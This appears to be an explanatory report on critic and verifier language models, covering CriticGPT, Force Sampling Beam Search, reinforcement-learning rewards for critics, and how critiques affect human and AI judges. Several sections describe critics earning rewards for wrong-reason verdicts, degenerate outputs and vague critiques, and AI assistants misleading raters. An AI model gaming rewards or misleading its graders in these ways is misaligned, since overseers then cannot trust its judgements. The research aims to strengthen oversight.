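# Critic Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning or Given More Inference Compute

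## Critic models and the two ways they go wrong

A critic model is a language model that takes a task and an answer and writes a critique, which identifies specific flaws in the answer. The answer may come from a person or another model. Many critiques also include a verdict, an overall judgement of the answer (accept, reject, or a score). People who want a critic mainly for its verdict tend to call it a verifier. AI developers use critics to help the people who grade model outputs, to supply rewards during training, and to check a model's attempts at a hard problem. Software teams use them to review code.

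A critic can fail by missing a flaw or by complaining about something that is false or doesn't matter. A critic that complains more will usually catch more flaws but also be wrong more often, so a claim that some method makes critics "better" means little without measuring both kinds of error. Developers now strengthen critics mostly by training them with reinforcement learning to reason before they criticise, or by giving them more computation for each answer.

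### One function, three complaints

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that returns n separate empty lists, and gets this:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The critic receives the request and the code. It sends back three complaints:

1. The expression `[[]] * n` creates n references to one list, so editing any of them changes them all.
2. The function crashes when n is 0.
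3. The name `n_lists` is not very descriptive.

The first complaint is correct, and the bug is serious. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) uses this function to show how a contractor plants a subtle bug in working code, which originally built each list separately. The second complaint is a hallucinated flaw, meaning a problem that does not exist. Python returns an empty list when n is 0, which is what the user would want. The third complaint is true but is a nitpick. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) defines nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful".

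A hallucinated flaw does more damage than a nitpick because a reader who believes it may break working code. But whether a criticism is a nitpick or a real flaw depends on the reader. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a verifier that rejected three of eleven valid proofs. It rejected two of them because they invert the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the problem's stated condition technically allows to be zero. A student might consider this objection fair, but specialists in the area would call it pedantic because they take for granted that the entries are positive.

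### Why anyone wanted critics

Chat assistants learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. By 2024 OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT's mistakes had become subtler and harder for its paid raters to spot. The training itself makes this worse because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, optimising against human judgement rewards work that looks correct to people, so the remaining errors are the kind they overlook.

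There is now direct evidence that people are falling behind models at finding errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave a clinician and several models flawed solutions to hard medical exam questions. The clinician identified the actual error in 34% of them and the best model in 80%. One clinician is a weak basis for comparison, and the researchers grant that a panel might have done better, but most real review is done by one person reading alone. Review by several people can also miss errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes an audit of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, which found fabricated citations in 53 of them after peer review.

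People build critic models on the assumption that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. A programmer who overlooked the shared list in `n_lists` can confirm a critic's complaint about it in seconds by running two lines of code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly and ran the first substantial test of it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They also conceded that it fails for some questions. For example, a critique of a plan for climate change may depend on economic claims that are as hard to judge as the plan.

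Their team at OpenAI trained language models to imitate critiques that paid labellers had written of summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, some working alone and some with eight model-written critiques. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. To check whether labellers were just accepting whatever the model offered, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted complaints valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so labellers caught more flaws with almost no loss of accuracy.

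The weaknesses of that study persist in later work. The largest part of the gain came from minor errors, and Saunders and colleagues describe some of the complaints as nit-picky. On summaries, a model's yes-or-no judgement about whether a flaw existed was a better guide to quality than its written critiques, and larger models did not close that gap. Because the models only imitated people, they were unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. Reinforcement learning was the obvious next step, and OpenAI used it two years later to train CriticGPT, with human ratings as the reward.

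### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward is checkable when a program can compute it, such as by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used only checkable rewards to train its first model, R1-Zero. It received rewards for correct final answers and a required format, and had no human examples of reasoning to copy. During training, its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew steadily longer. A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write out a long line of thought before it answers.

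Critic training is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the quality of a critique or verdict, whereas R1's reward came from solving problems. A program can easily check a verdict if somebody already knows whether the answer is flawed, but checking the complaints in a critique is much harder.

DeepSeek's training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), recurs throughout work on critics. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 16 in R1's case, and scores each one against the rest:

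advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 outputs are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right output a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal.

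PPO, an older method, uses a second network, the value function, to estimate how well an output should do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by dropping this network. Many papers call the value function a "critic", but it outputs a number, not written critiques, and is unrelated to critic models.

Test-time compute is the computation spent running a model after training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) divides it into sequential and parallel forms. In the sequential form, a critic reasons for longer before delivering one critique. In the parallel form, it produces many independent critiques of the same answer, which must then be combined or ranked. One rule for combining them is pessimistic aggregation, which rejects the answer if any critique rejects it.

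More computation does not reliably improve accuracy. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the cost of every call a model made, including its critiques of its own work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems in one attempt, at about 5 cents per problem. Critiquing and revising its answer raised this to 80% for 10 cents, and writing three answers and choosing among them raised it to 87% for 18 cents. On multi-step tasks in simulated apps, however, a self-review after every two steps lowered the same model's success rate from 49% to 34%.

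### Scoring a critic

A critic's catch rate, or recall, is the share of flawed answers that it rejects. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it rejects. Its precision is the share of rejected answers that are flawed.

Researchers can also score each complaint separately. The catch rate is then the share of known flaws that the critique names, and precision is the share of complaints that are right. A false-alarm rate makes little sense here, because nobody can count the flaws a function doesn't have. The critique of `n_lists` is perfect when scored by answer, because it rejects a flawed function. When each complaint is scored, it still catches the one known bug, but its precision is only one in three, or two in three if nitpicks count as right. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the problem with two critiques. One describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim,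 while the other raises two minor quibbles and makes no mistake. Most programmers would prefer the first, despite its false claim.

A worse problem with scoring by answer is that it credits correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. Had the critic rejected `n_lists` solely for the imaginary crash at zero, its verdict would still have counted as a catch. Meta-verification avoids this by checking whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify its verdict. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applied it to critiques of advanced mathematical proofs and found that scoring verdicts alone "substantially overestimates verification ability". The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 65.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines performance on valid and invalid proofs. Meta-verification is also hard. When Recchia and colleagues showed models arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program for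 faulty reasons, the best model identified the fault 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human experts.

Comparing figures across papers can also mislead, because papers differ in which class they call "positive". In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers in training, a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. For Sun, it is a valid proof that the verifier rejects. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) count sound proofs as positive, while Kim and colleagues count fabricated citations.

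| Work | "Positive" means | Catch rate appears as | False-alarm rate appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Checking the Checkers* | answer accepted | 1 − false-positive rate | false-negative rate |
| Huang and colleagues | proof sound | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Sun | proof rejected | invalid proofs minus false negatives (a count) | false positives (a count) |
| Kim and colleagues | citation fabricated | detection rate | false-positive rate |

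From here on, this report uses catch rate, false-alarm rate and precision in place of the papers' own labels. For example, *Checking the Checkers* reports that one language-model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a standard set of mathematics problems, which is a catch rate of about 66% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%. The paper also reports that another verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, caught 98% of wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting text, but rejected 39% of the correct answers. Verifiers can therefore lean either way, though the synthesis finds that most lean towards accepting, and *AdvancedMathBench* likewise identifies accepting flawed proofs as the main weakness.

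False-alarm rates can also be inflated because the people who label answers "sound" make mistakes. Huang and colleagues rechecked by hand proofs that human graders had passed but their verifiers had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, 9 pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed, 9 pointed to something minor, and 2 were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Labelling errors therefore account for part of a strong critic's measured false-alarm rate, but little of a weak critic's.

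### Precision when flaws are rare

Precision depends on how common flaws are, as well as on the critic. Let p be the share of answers that are flawed, C the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate. Flawed answers that the critic rejects make up pC of the total. Sound answers that it rejects make up (1 − p)F. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

precision = pC / (pC + (1 − p)F)

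A critic that most people would call good can be wrong in slightly more than half of its rejections when few answers are flawed. If a critic catches 80% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of sound ones, and 10% of the 1,000 answers it reviews are flawed, it rejects 80 of the 100 flawed answers and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Of its 170 rejections, 80 are right, so its precision is about 47%.

The same critic would have a precision of 89% on a test set where half the answers are flawed. Many benchmarks have roughly that share of flawed answers, so their precision figures can be a poor guide to how a critic will perform in the field. The gain in precision also depends on which rate a developer improves. With 10% of answers flawed, raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% lifts precision only to 53%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate to 5% lifts it to 64%.

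The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds that a rejection is right equal p/(1 − p) multiplied by C/F. The first factor depends on how common flaws are in the answers, so the critic controls only the second. In the example, the factors are 1/9 and 8, which gives odds of 8 to 9. For any given pool of answers, the critic with the higher C/F has the higher precision, however rare the flaws are.

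Kim and colleagues applied this formula to models that check whether a paper's citations exist and are accurate, assuming that 2% of citations are bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the bad citations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, giving it a precision of about 16%, the best of the independent checkers they tested. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91%, but its false-alarm rate of 15% lowered its precision to about 11%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also caught 91%, but it flagged 70% of the good citations, so fewer than 3 in 100 of its flags would be right. Rewording the prompt changed a single model's false-alarm rate by between 10 and 37 percentage points.

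## CriticGPT: training on human ratings and searching over critiques

In June 2024 OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a critic built from the GPT-4 family of models to review code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on human ratings of critiques, then used extra test-time compute to search among many candidate critiques of each answer. CriticGPT predates reasoning models and wrote its critiques without reasoning first. As a product it is long out of date, but it already showed most of the problems that later critics had.

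A CriticGPT critique quotes passages, called highlights, from the answer and comments on each. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT quoted that line and commented that someone could get past the check with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) or a similarly named directory. This is a security hole, since `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` passes the check. The fix CriticGPT named, `os.path.commonpath`, blocks similarly named directories but not symbolic links, because it also compares only the text of the paths.

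The same critique also criticized the function for opening files only for reading and for printing error messages, and concluded that "these issues must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated how serious the other issues were.

### Planting bugs and rating critiques

The first step in creating the training data was to add bugs to code. A contractor took a question and a ChatGPT answer consisting mostly of Python, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. The shared-list bug in `n_lists` is an example. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, contractors ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. OpenAI also replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project,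 so that contractors weren't just learning to fool an old one.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", the form's term for a hallucinated flaw. The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating. Contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques.

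A reward model, a separate network that predicts human ratings, learned from the overall rankings. PPO then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT's reward was therefore a prediction of what contractors would like, whereas many later critics are rewarded based on checkable outcomes. The paper's token counts imply that the training data contained about 7,300 sabotaged answers and 5,700 unmodified ones.

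Inserting bugs by hand is slower than collecting ratings on ordinary ChatGPT code, but a contractor who planted a bug already knows what a good critique should mention. Many ordinary answers have no serious bug to find. When one does, a rater who doesn't know about the bug may not notice that every critique missed it, and may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true. Style then has more influence on the rating.

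Data on rater agreement support this reasoning. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught a specified bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques on unmodified, low-rated code from ChatGPT's data, they often disagreed about which was better. Agreement improved significantly when the code had a planted bug and a description of it. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any sabotaged code, and these did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. GPT-4, not people, graded that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Still, it fits the explanation that disagreement among raters produces a poor reward model and therefore a poor critic.

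The drawback is that people do not plant the same bugs that models write. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to leave out kinds of error that contractors had rarely inserted. The researchers therefore tested it on two sets of code, one with planted bugs held back from training and one with naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. The natural bugs are more realistic, but because someone had already caught them all, they provide little evidence about the errors that people overlook.

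### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning alone made the critic conservative. Its complaints were more often right, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT, perhaps partly because CriticGPT received less fine-tuning compute. When McAleese and colleagues compared it with a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of compute, CriticGPT had higher precision and a higher catch rate.

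To recover the missing coverage, they devised Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the critic keep adding complaints and uses the reward model to discard the weaker results:

1. Add the characters that open a quotation to the start of the critique, so that the critic must quote part of the answer and comment on it. Sample n = 4 continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best k = 2.
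3. Remove the end marker from each of the two, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing. Open a new quotation to force another complaint, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep scoring, selecting and extending until there have been d = 4 rounds of sampling.
5. Choose among all the critiques from every round by finding the one with the highest total:

total = reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

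The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways each, which produces 8 more. The search then chooses among all 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, which the paper writes as n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. Critiques from early rounds remain candidates, so the search can still return a short critique if the later additions were bad.

The length modifier determines how much an extra complaint is worth. Suppose the search has produced two critiques of `n_lists`, with these invented reward scores:

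| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list only | 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Shared list, crash at zero, vague name | 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The reward model scores the short critique 0.6 higher, but the long one has two more highlights, so the long one wins once the modifier exceeds 0.3. In this case, the long critique adds only a hallucinated flaw and a nitpick. If the function had contained a second bug, though, a longer critique would have been more likely to name it.

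McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four or five highlights. Their main results mostly use the setting that averages four. Changing the setting doesn't require retraining the critic, which is useful because nobody knew which balance would be best for the people rating ChatGPT's answers.

When the researchers ran the search on ordinary ChatGPT with the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached CriticGPT's precision, so CriticGPT's training still mattered. Training and search also share a weakness, because both rely on the same reward model. If a type of hallucinated flaw regularly fooled the contractors, the reward model would learn to score it highly, and sampling 28 critiques would give the search more chances to find one containing that type of flaw.

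### Results against human reviewers

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ordinary ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. OpenAI's announcement gives the 63% figure for the comparison with ChatGPT, while the paper's abstract gives it for the comparison with people, which has caused some confusion. The paper reports 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the preference over human critiques would run from about 58% to 67%, so the advantage is real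 but moderate. On planted bugs, which resemble the training data, contractors preferred CriticGPT to people more than 80% of the time.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They also say that some people could surely outperform the models, and they describe the contractors who did the reviewing as representative, not as the best available.

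To compare critic training with using a bigger model, McAleese and colleagues trained versions of ChatGPT and CriticGPT at a range of sizes and measured how often each missed a planted bug. Larger models missed fewer bugs. Extrapolating ChatGPT's trend suggested that it would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match the largest CriticGPT used without search. The researchers call this extrapolation naive. It goes well beyond the largest model they tested, and it applies to planted bugs, where CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on similar examples.

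The paper's most quoted result comes from running CriticGPT, without search, on a large number of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

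The two percentages cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of errors found. The 24% counts only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. If it flagged half of all the answers, for example, the reviewers would have confirmed serious problems in 12% of the total. Some reviewers may also have accepted an incorrect complaint. Even so, the result shows that a critic trained mostly on code could direct people to problems in other kinds of answers that a first reading had missed. Starting with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores made reviewers more likely to find a real problem and reduced the rate of hallucinated ones.

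OpenAI also trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, to test whether a verdict alone would work as well as a critique. Verdicts had worked better in Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries, but on code the critics often succeeded where the classifiers failed. Among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

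### People working with the critic

For some reviews, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written and could edit it freely. They mostly filtered its comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often added their own.

This explains why the teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. Compared with people working alone, the teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques, but with more hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues plotted every reviewer by how comprehensive its critiques were and how well they avoided spurious complaints. Changing the length modifier moved CriticGPT along a frontier, where it could improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. The teams lay beyond that frontier, so human filtering achieved a combination that no setting of the search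 could.

Whether the teams were better overall depends on what one values. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, no higher than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites CriticGPT as a case where people with AI help did better than people alone but no better than the AI alone. That is fair for comprehensiveness and overall preference, but it leaves out the reduction in spurious complaints, which matters a great deal if someone will act on each one.

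The Google DeepMind experiments by Jain and colleagues also show how an AI assistant can mislead the people it is supposed to help. Raters checked the accuracy of individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The assistant searched the web, selected evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a judgement, and different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

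Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only the search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, but when they also saw the assistant's reasoning and judgement, they did not do significantly better than without help. Raters who saw everything except the assistant's confidence score were 86% accurate when the assistant was right, but significantly less accurate than raters without help when it was wrong. The search results and quotations alone improved accuracy when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and seeing everything, including the confidence score, made them less accurate.

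A CriticGPT critique is closer to the full display, since it includes both a claim that something is wrong and an argument for that claim. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. Running the code will expose some hallucinated problems, but there may be no quick way to test a claim about a possible security risk.

### What CriticGPT could not do

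Critic training lowered the rate of hallucinated flaws and nitpicks compared with ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate as "still quite high". In one of their samples, a review of a short encryption program, CriticGPT reported at least one bug that did not exist.

The code was also easy to review in some respects. The sabotaged answers averaged about 400 tokens, a few dozen lines at most, and the critic never had to search several files. The researchers did not study bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of a program, which are hard to show in a single quoted passage. OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment.

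A larger gap is that the project was meant to improve ChatGPT itself through better ratings, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether it would. That would have meant training one model with critic-assisted ratings and another without, then comparing their code, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They point out that this assumption could fail if a critic pushes all raters towards the same mistake, because reinforcement learning is good at exploiting consistent errors. Unassisted raters make more varied mistakes.

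The CriticGPT researchers ran one experiment that directly measured whether critiques helped people judge code correctly, and the results were broadly negative. They sampled many solutions to hard competition problems and used test suites to find pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run any code. Some also saw a critique of each solution. Contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, and the critiques did not help them significantly.

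McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little compute. They had sampled many times to find programs with hard-to-see bugs, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each program. The critic was also an early version and ran without the search. They did not test it with substantially more compute, so it is unclear whether the approach fails on hard code or this critic was too weak.

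Later work with AI judges instead of people offers a more specific explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answer was correct. The judge read the stronger model's defence of its answer, either alone or with a response from a critic, which was the same stronger model and could agree or disagree with the answer. They tested three pairs of models on 976 competition programming problems, and the critic helped in only one pair. In that pair, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points, or by 7 with a simpler prompt, on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight.

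In the two pairs that saw no benefit, the critic had nothing useful to add because it was no better than the judge at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The judges also checked answers less carefully when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by one judge, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, the judge had independently checked the answer 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's complaint without testing it.

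The critic also helped both pairs of stronger models that Elasky and colleagues tested on visual logic puzzles. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false-alarm rate stayed roughly the same. The critic's first message produced the entire gain, and later rounds of argument almost never changed the verdict. The condition fits OpenAI's earlier failure, in which the critic could not spot the bugs that the contractors were missing, though five pairs is a small sample and people may not read critiques the way these judges did.

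## Reinforcement learning rewards for critics

CriticGPT's training needed many human ratings. Researchers have since trained critics without anyone rating individual critiques. One method rewards the critic for correctly judging whether an answer is sound or flawed, which requires only a set of labelled answers. Another gives the critique to a generator, the model that writes the answers, and rewards the critic if the revised answer is correct. Some researchers combine the two. These rewards are easy to compute because a program doesn't have to assess the critique itself, but this also means that a critic can be rewarded for a bad critique.

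### The same critiques under three rewards

The flawed version of `n_lists` returns `[[]] * n`, while a sound version returns `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which builds a new list each time. Suppose a critic writes the critiques below and the generator revises the function after reading each one. A correct verdict earns a verdict reward of 1, and a correct revised function earns a repair reward of 1. The last column adds the repair reward to 0.2 times the verdict reward, a weighting taken from Critique-RL, which is described below.

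| Function | Critique | Verdict | Revised function | Verdict reward | Repair reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | All n entries are the same list | Reject | Fixed | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Flawed | It crashes when n is 0 (false) | Reject | Still shares one list | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Flawed | "Rewrite this more carefully" | Reject | Fixed by luck | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Flawed | Fine, but a loop would be clearer | Accept | Fixed | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
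| Sound | No complaints | Accept | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Sound | It crashes when n is 0 (false) | Reject | Harmless check added | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sound | `[[]] * n` would be faster | Reject | Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vague request to rewrite the function gets the same reward as the accurate diagnosis, whichever reward the critic is trained on. The critique that reports a nonexistent crash gets the full verdict reward when the function is flawed and the full repair reward when the function is correct.

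### Rewarding a correct verdict

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) used the verdict reward to train critics of mathematical proofs. This required many proofs with reliable labels, and labelling them all by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours. Instead, three language models judged each machine-written proof five times in total, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five judgements agreed. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, prompt and the model that wrote them, had people check a sample from each of the 30 groups, and discarded 12 groups. In the other 18, people agreed with the models' labels 94.3% of the time on average. The final set of 20,904 examples also included reference solutions, some students' work and some deliberately worthless proofs, and took less than 100 hours of human checking.

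During training, the critic reads a problem and a proof and samples a group of outputs, each with reasoning and a verdict. A program gives a reward of 1 to each output whose verdict matches the label and 0 to the others. GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, then makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

A random guess earns this reward about half the time. Some early outputs contained repeated phrases, loops or verdicts with almost no argument, but still earned the reward when the verdict was right. Training then made such outputs more common, and in the failed runs the researchers inspected, the critic often broke down within 5 to 10 updates. They added a second language model that cancels the reward when it detects these symptoms. It flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in one stretch of training. It does not check the mathematics, so a fluent but wrong argument for the right verdict still earns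 full reward.

Standard GRPO also favoured brief, superficial acceptances. Accepting a proof takes fewer words than explaining where it fails, and critics tend to accept at the start of training. Because standard GRPO gives each output about the same total weight, each word of a short output gets more weight. Giving every word equal weight instead made the critic's outputs rambling, so the researchers settled on a mixture of the two weightings.

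They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On 238 human-labelled proofs, verdict accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8B model, from 71.9% to 79.0% for the 14B model, and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32B model. The 32B model also improved on two test sets that other groups had built, from 70.2% to 81.3% on the Open Proof Corpus and from 56.9% to 69.4% on ProofBench.

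Yang, Wang and colleagues also report the 8B model's results on three types of invalid proof. Weighting these results by how common each type was gives a catch rate of about 44% before training and 57% after, so the trained model still accepted more than 4 in 10 invalid proofs. Combined with the overall accuracy, these catch rates imply a false-alarm rate of 9% to 10% both before and after training. Nearly all of this model's improvement therefore came from catching more invalid proofs.

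The main loophole in the verdict reward is that a critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often this happens when models choose the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with a correct choice 26% of the time, and a 7B model built for judging did so 44% of the time. These rates may be somewhat high because the test graded critiques by their similarity to human ones and could have penalized valid but unusual reasons. When models solved mathematics problems, they very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A number is much harder to guess than one of two options, so a reward that works well for training solvers can work less well for training critics.

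*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that models trained only to choose correctly gave less consistent reasons as training went on. Rewarding them only when both the choice and the reasons were right raised the consistency score from 25% to 37%. Meta-verification rewards, covered in a later section, extend this idea to the individual complaints in a critique.

A critic that looks for only one kind of error has fewer ways to be right for the wrong reason. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to check whether a model has misquoted a table or left out data it needed. In one of their examples, a model listed every row of a table except the one for 23 October. The critic reads the table, a question about it and a segment of the model's response, then answers whether the segment contains such an error. A "yes" can refer to few other problems,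 although the critic may still have based it on the wrong cell.

The critic started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the labels. When the researchers tried reinforcement learning straight away, the model produced malformed output, such as repeated tags around its verdict. So they first trained it to imitate 2,000 of Claude's judgements, then rewarded it for verdicts that matched Claude's labels on 5,712 further segments. This also rewarded the critic for repeating Claude's mistakes.

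On a test of 3,600 segments, half of which contained errors, training raised the critic's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate) from 69.5% to 78.2%. A critic that reported an error in every segment would score 66.7%, only 2.8 points below the untrained model.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues also trained a version on errors that a program had inserted into sound responses. This version improved on responses similar to its training data but got worse on financial tables and on responses from a different kind of model, Llama 4 Scout. In CriticGPT's training, by contrast, people inserted the errors.

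Generators gave more correct answers when they rewrote each segment until the table critic accepted it, up to a limit of eight tries. For a 7B reasoning model answering questions about Wikipedia tables, the share of responses with table errors fell from 46.0% to 30.6%, and the share with correct final answers rose from 49.5% to 54.0%. For Qwen3-8B, which made fewer errors to begin with, the share with correct final answers rose only from 77.1% to 78.3%.

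### Rewarding a successful repair

A verdict reward gives the critic no reason to explain how to fix anything. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded critiques that led to working code. Their method, CTRL, trains a critic on 18,820 competitive programming problems as follows:

1. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, writes four solutions to a problem.
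2. The critic, which starts from the same model, writes eight critiques of each solution. Each contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
3. The generator revises the solution in response to each critique.
4. A program runs the revised solutions against the problem's tests. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO compares the eight rewards and updates the critic. The generator stays fixed.

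The critic does not see the test results and cannot run code. But before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues had the model write critiques using the test results as a hint, then trained it to produce the same critiques without the hint.

The repair reward gives credit for lucky revisions. Suppose all eight critiques of a solution are useless but one revision happens to pass. GRPO assigns the critique that led to that revision an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Over thousands of problems this noise should mostly cancel out, because useless critiques of every style will sometimes be followed by a passing revision. It won't cancel out if a vague critique does help. A request to start again gives the generator a second attempt, which sometimes succeeds whatever the critique says about the first. CTRL's preparatory training encouraged such requests, because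 the hint for solutions that failed every test was to give brief feedback asking for a fresh start.

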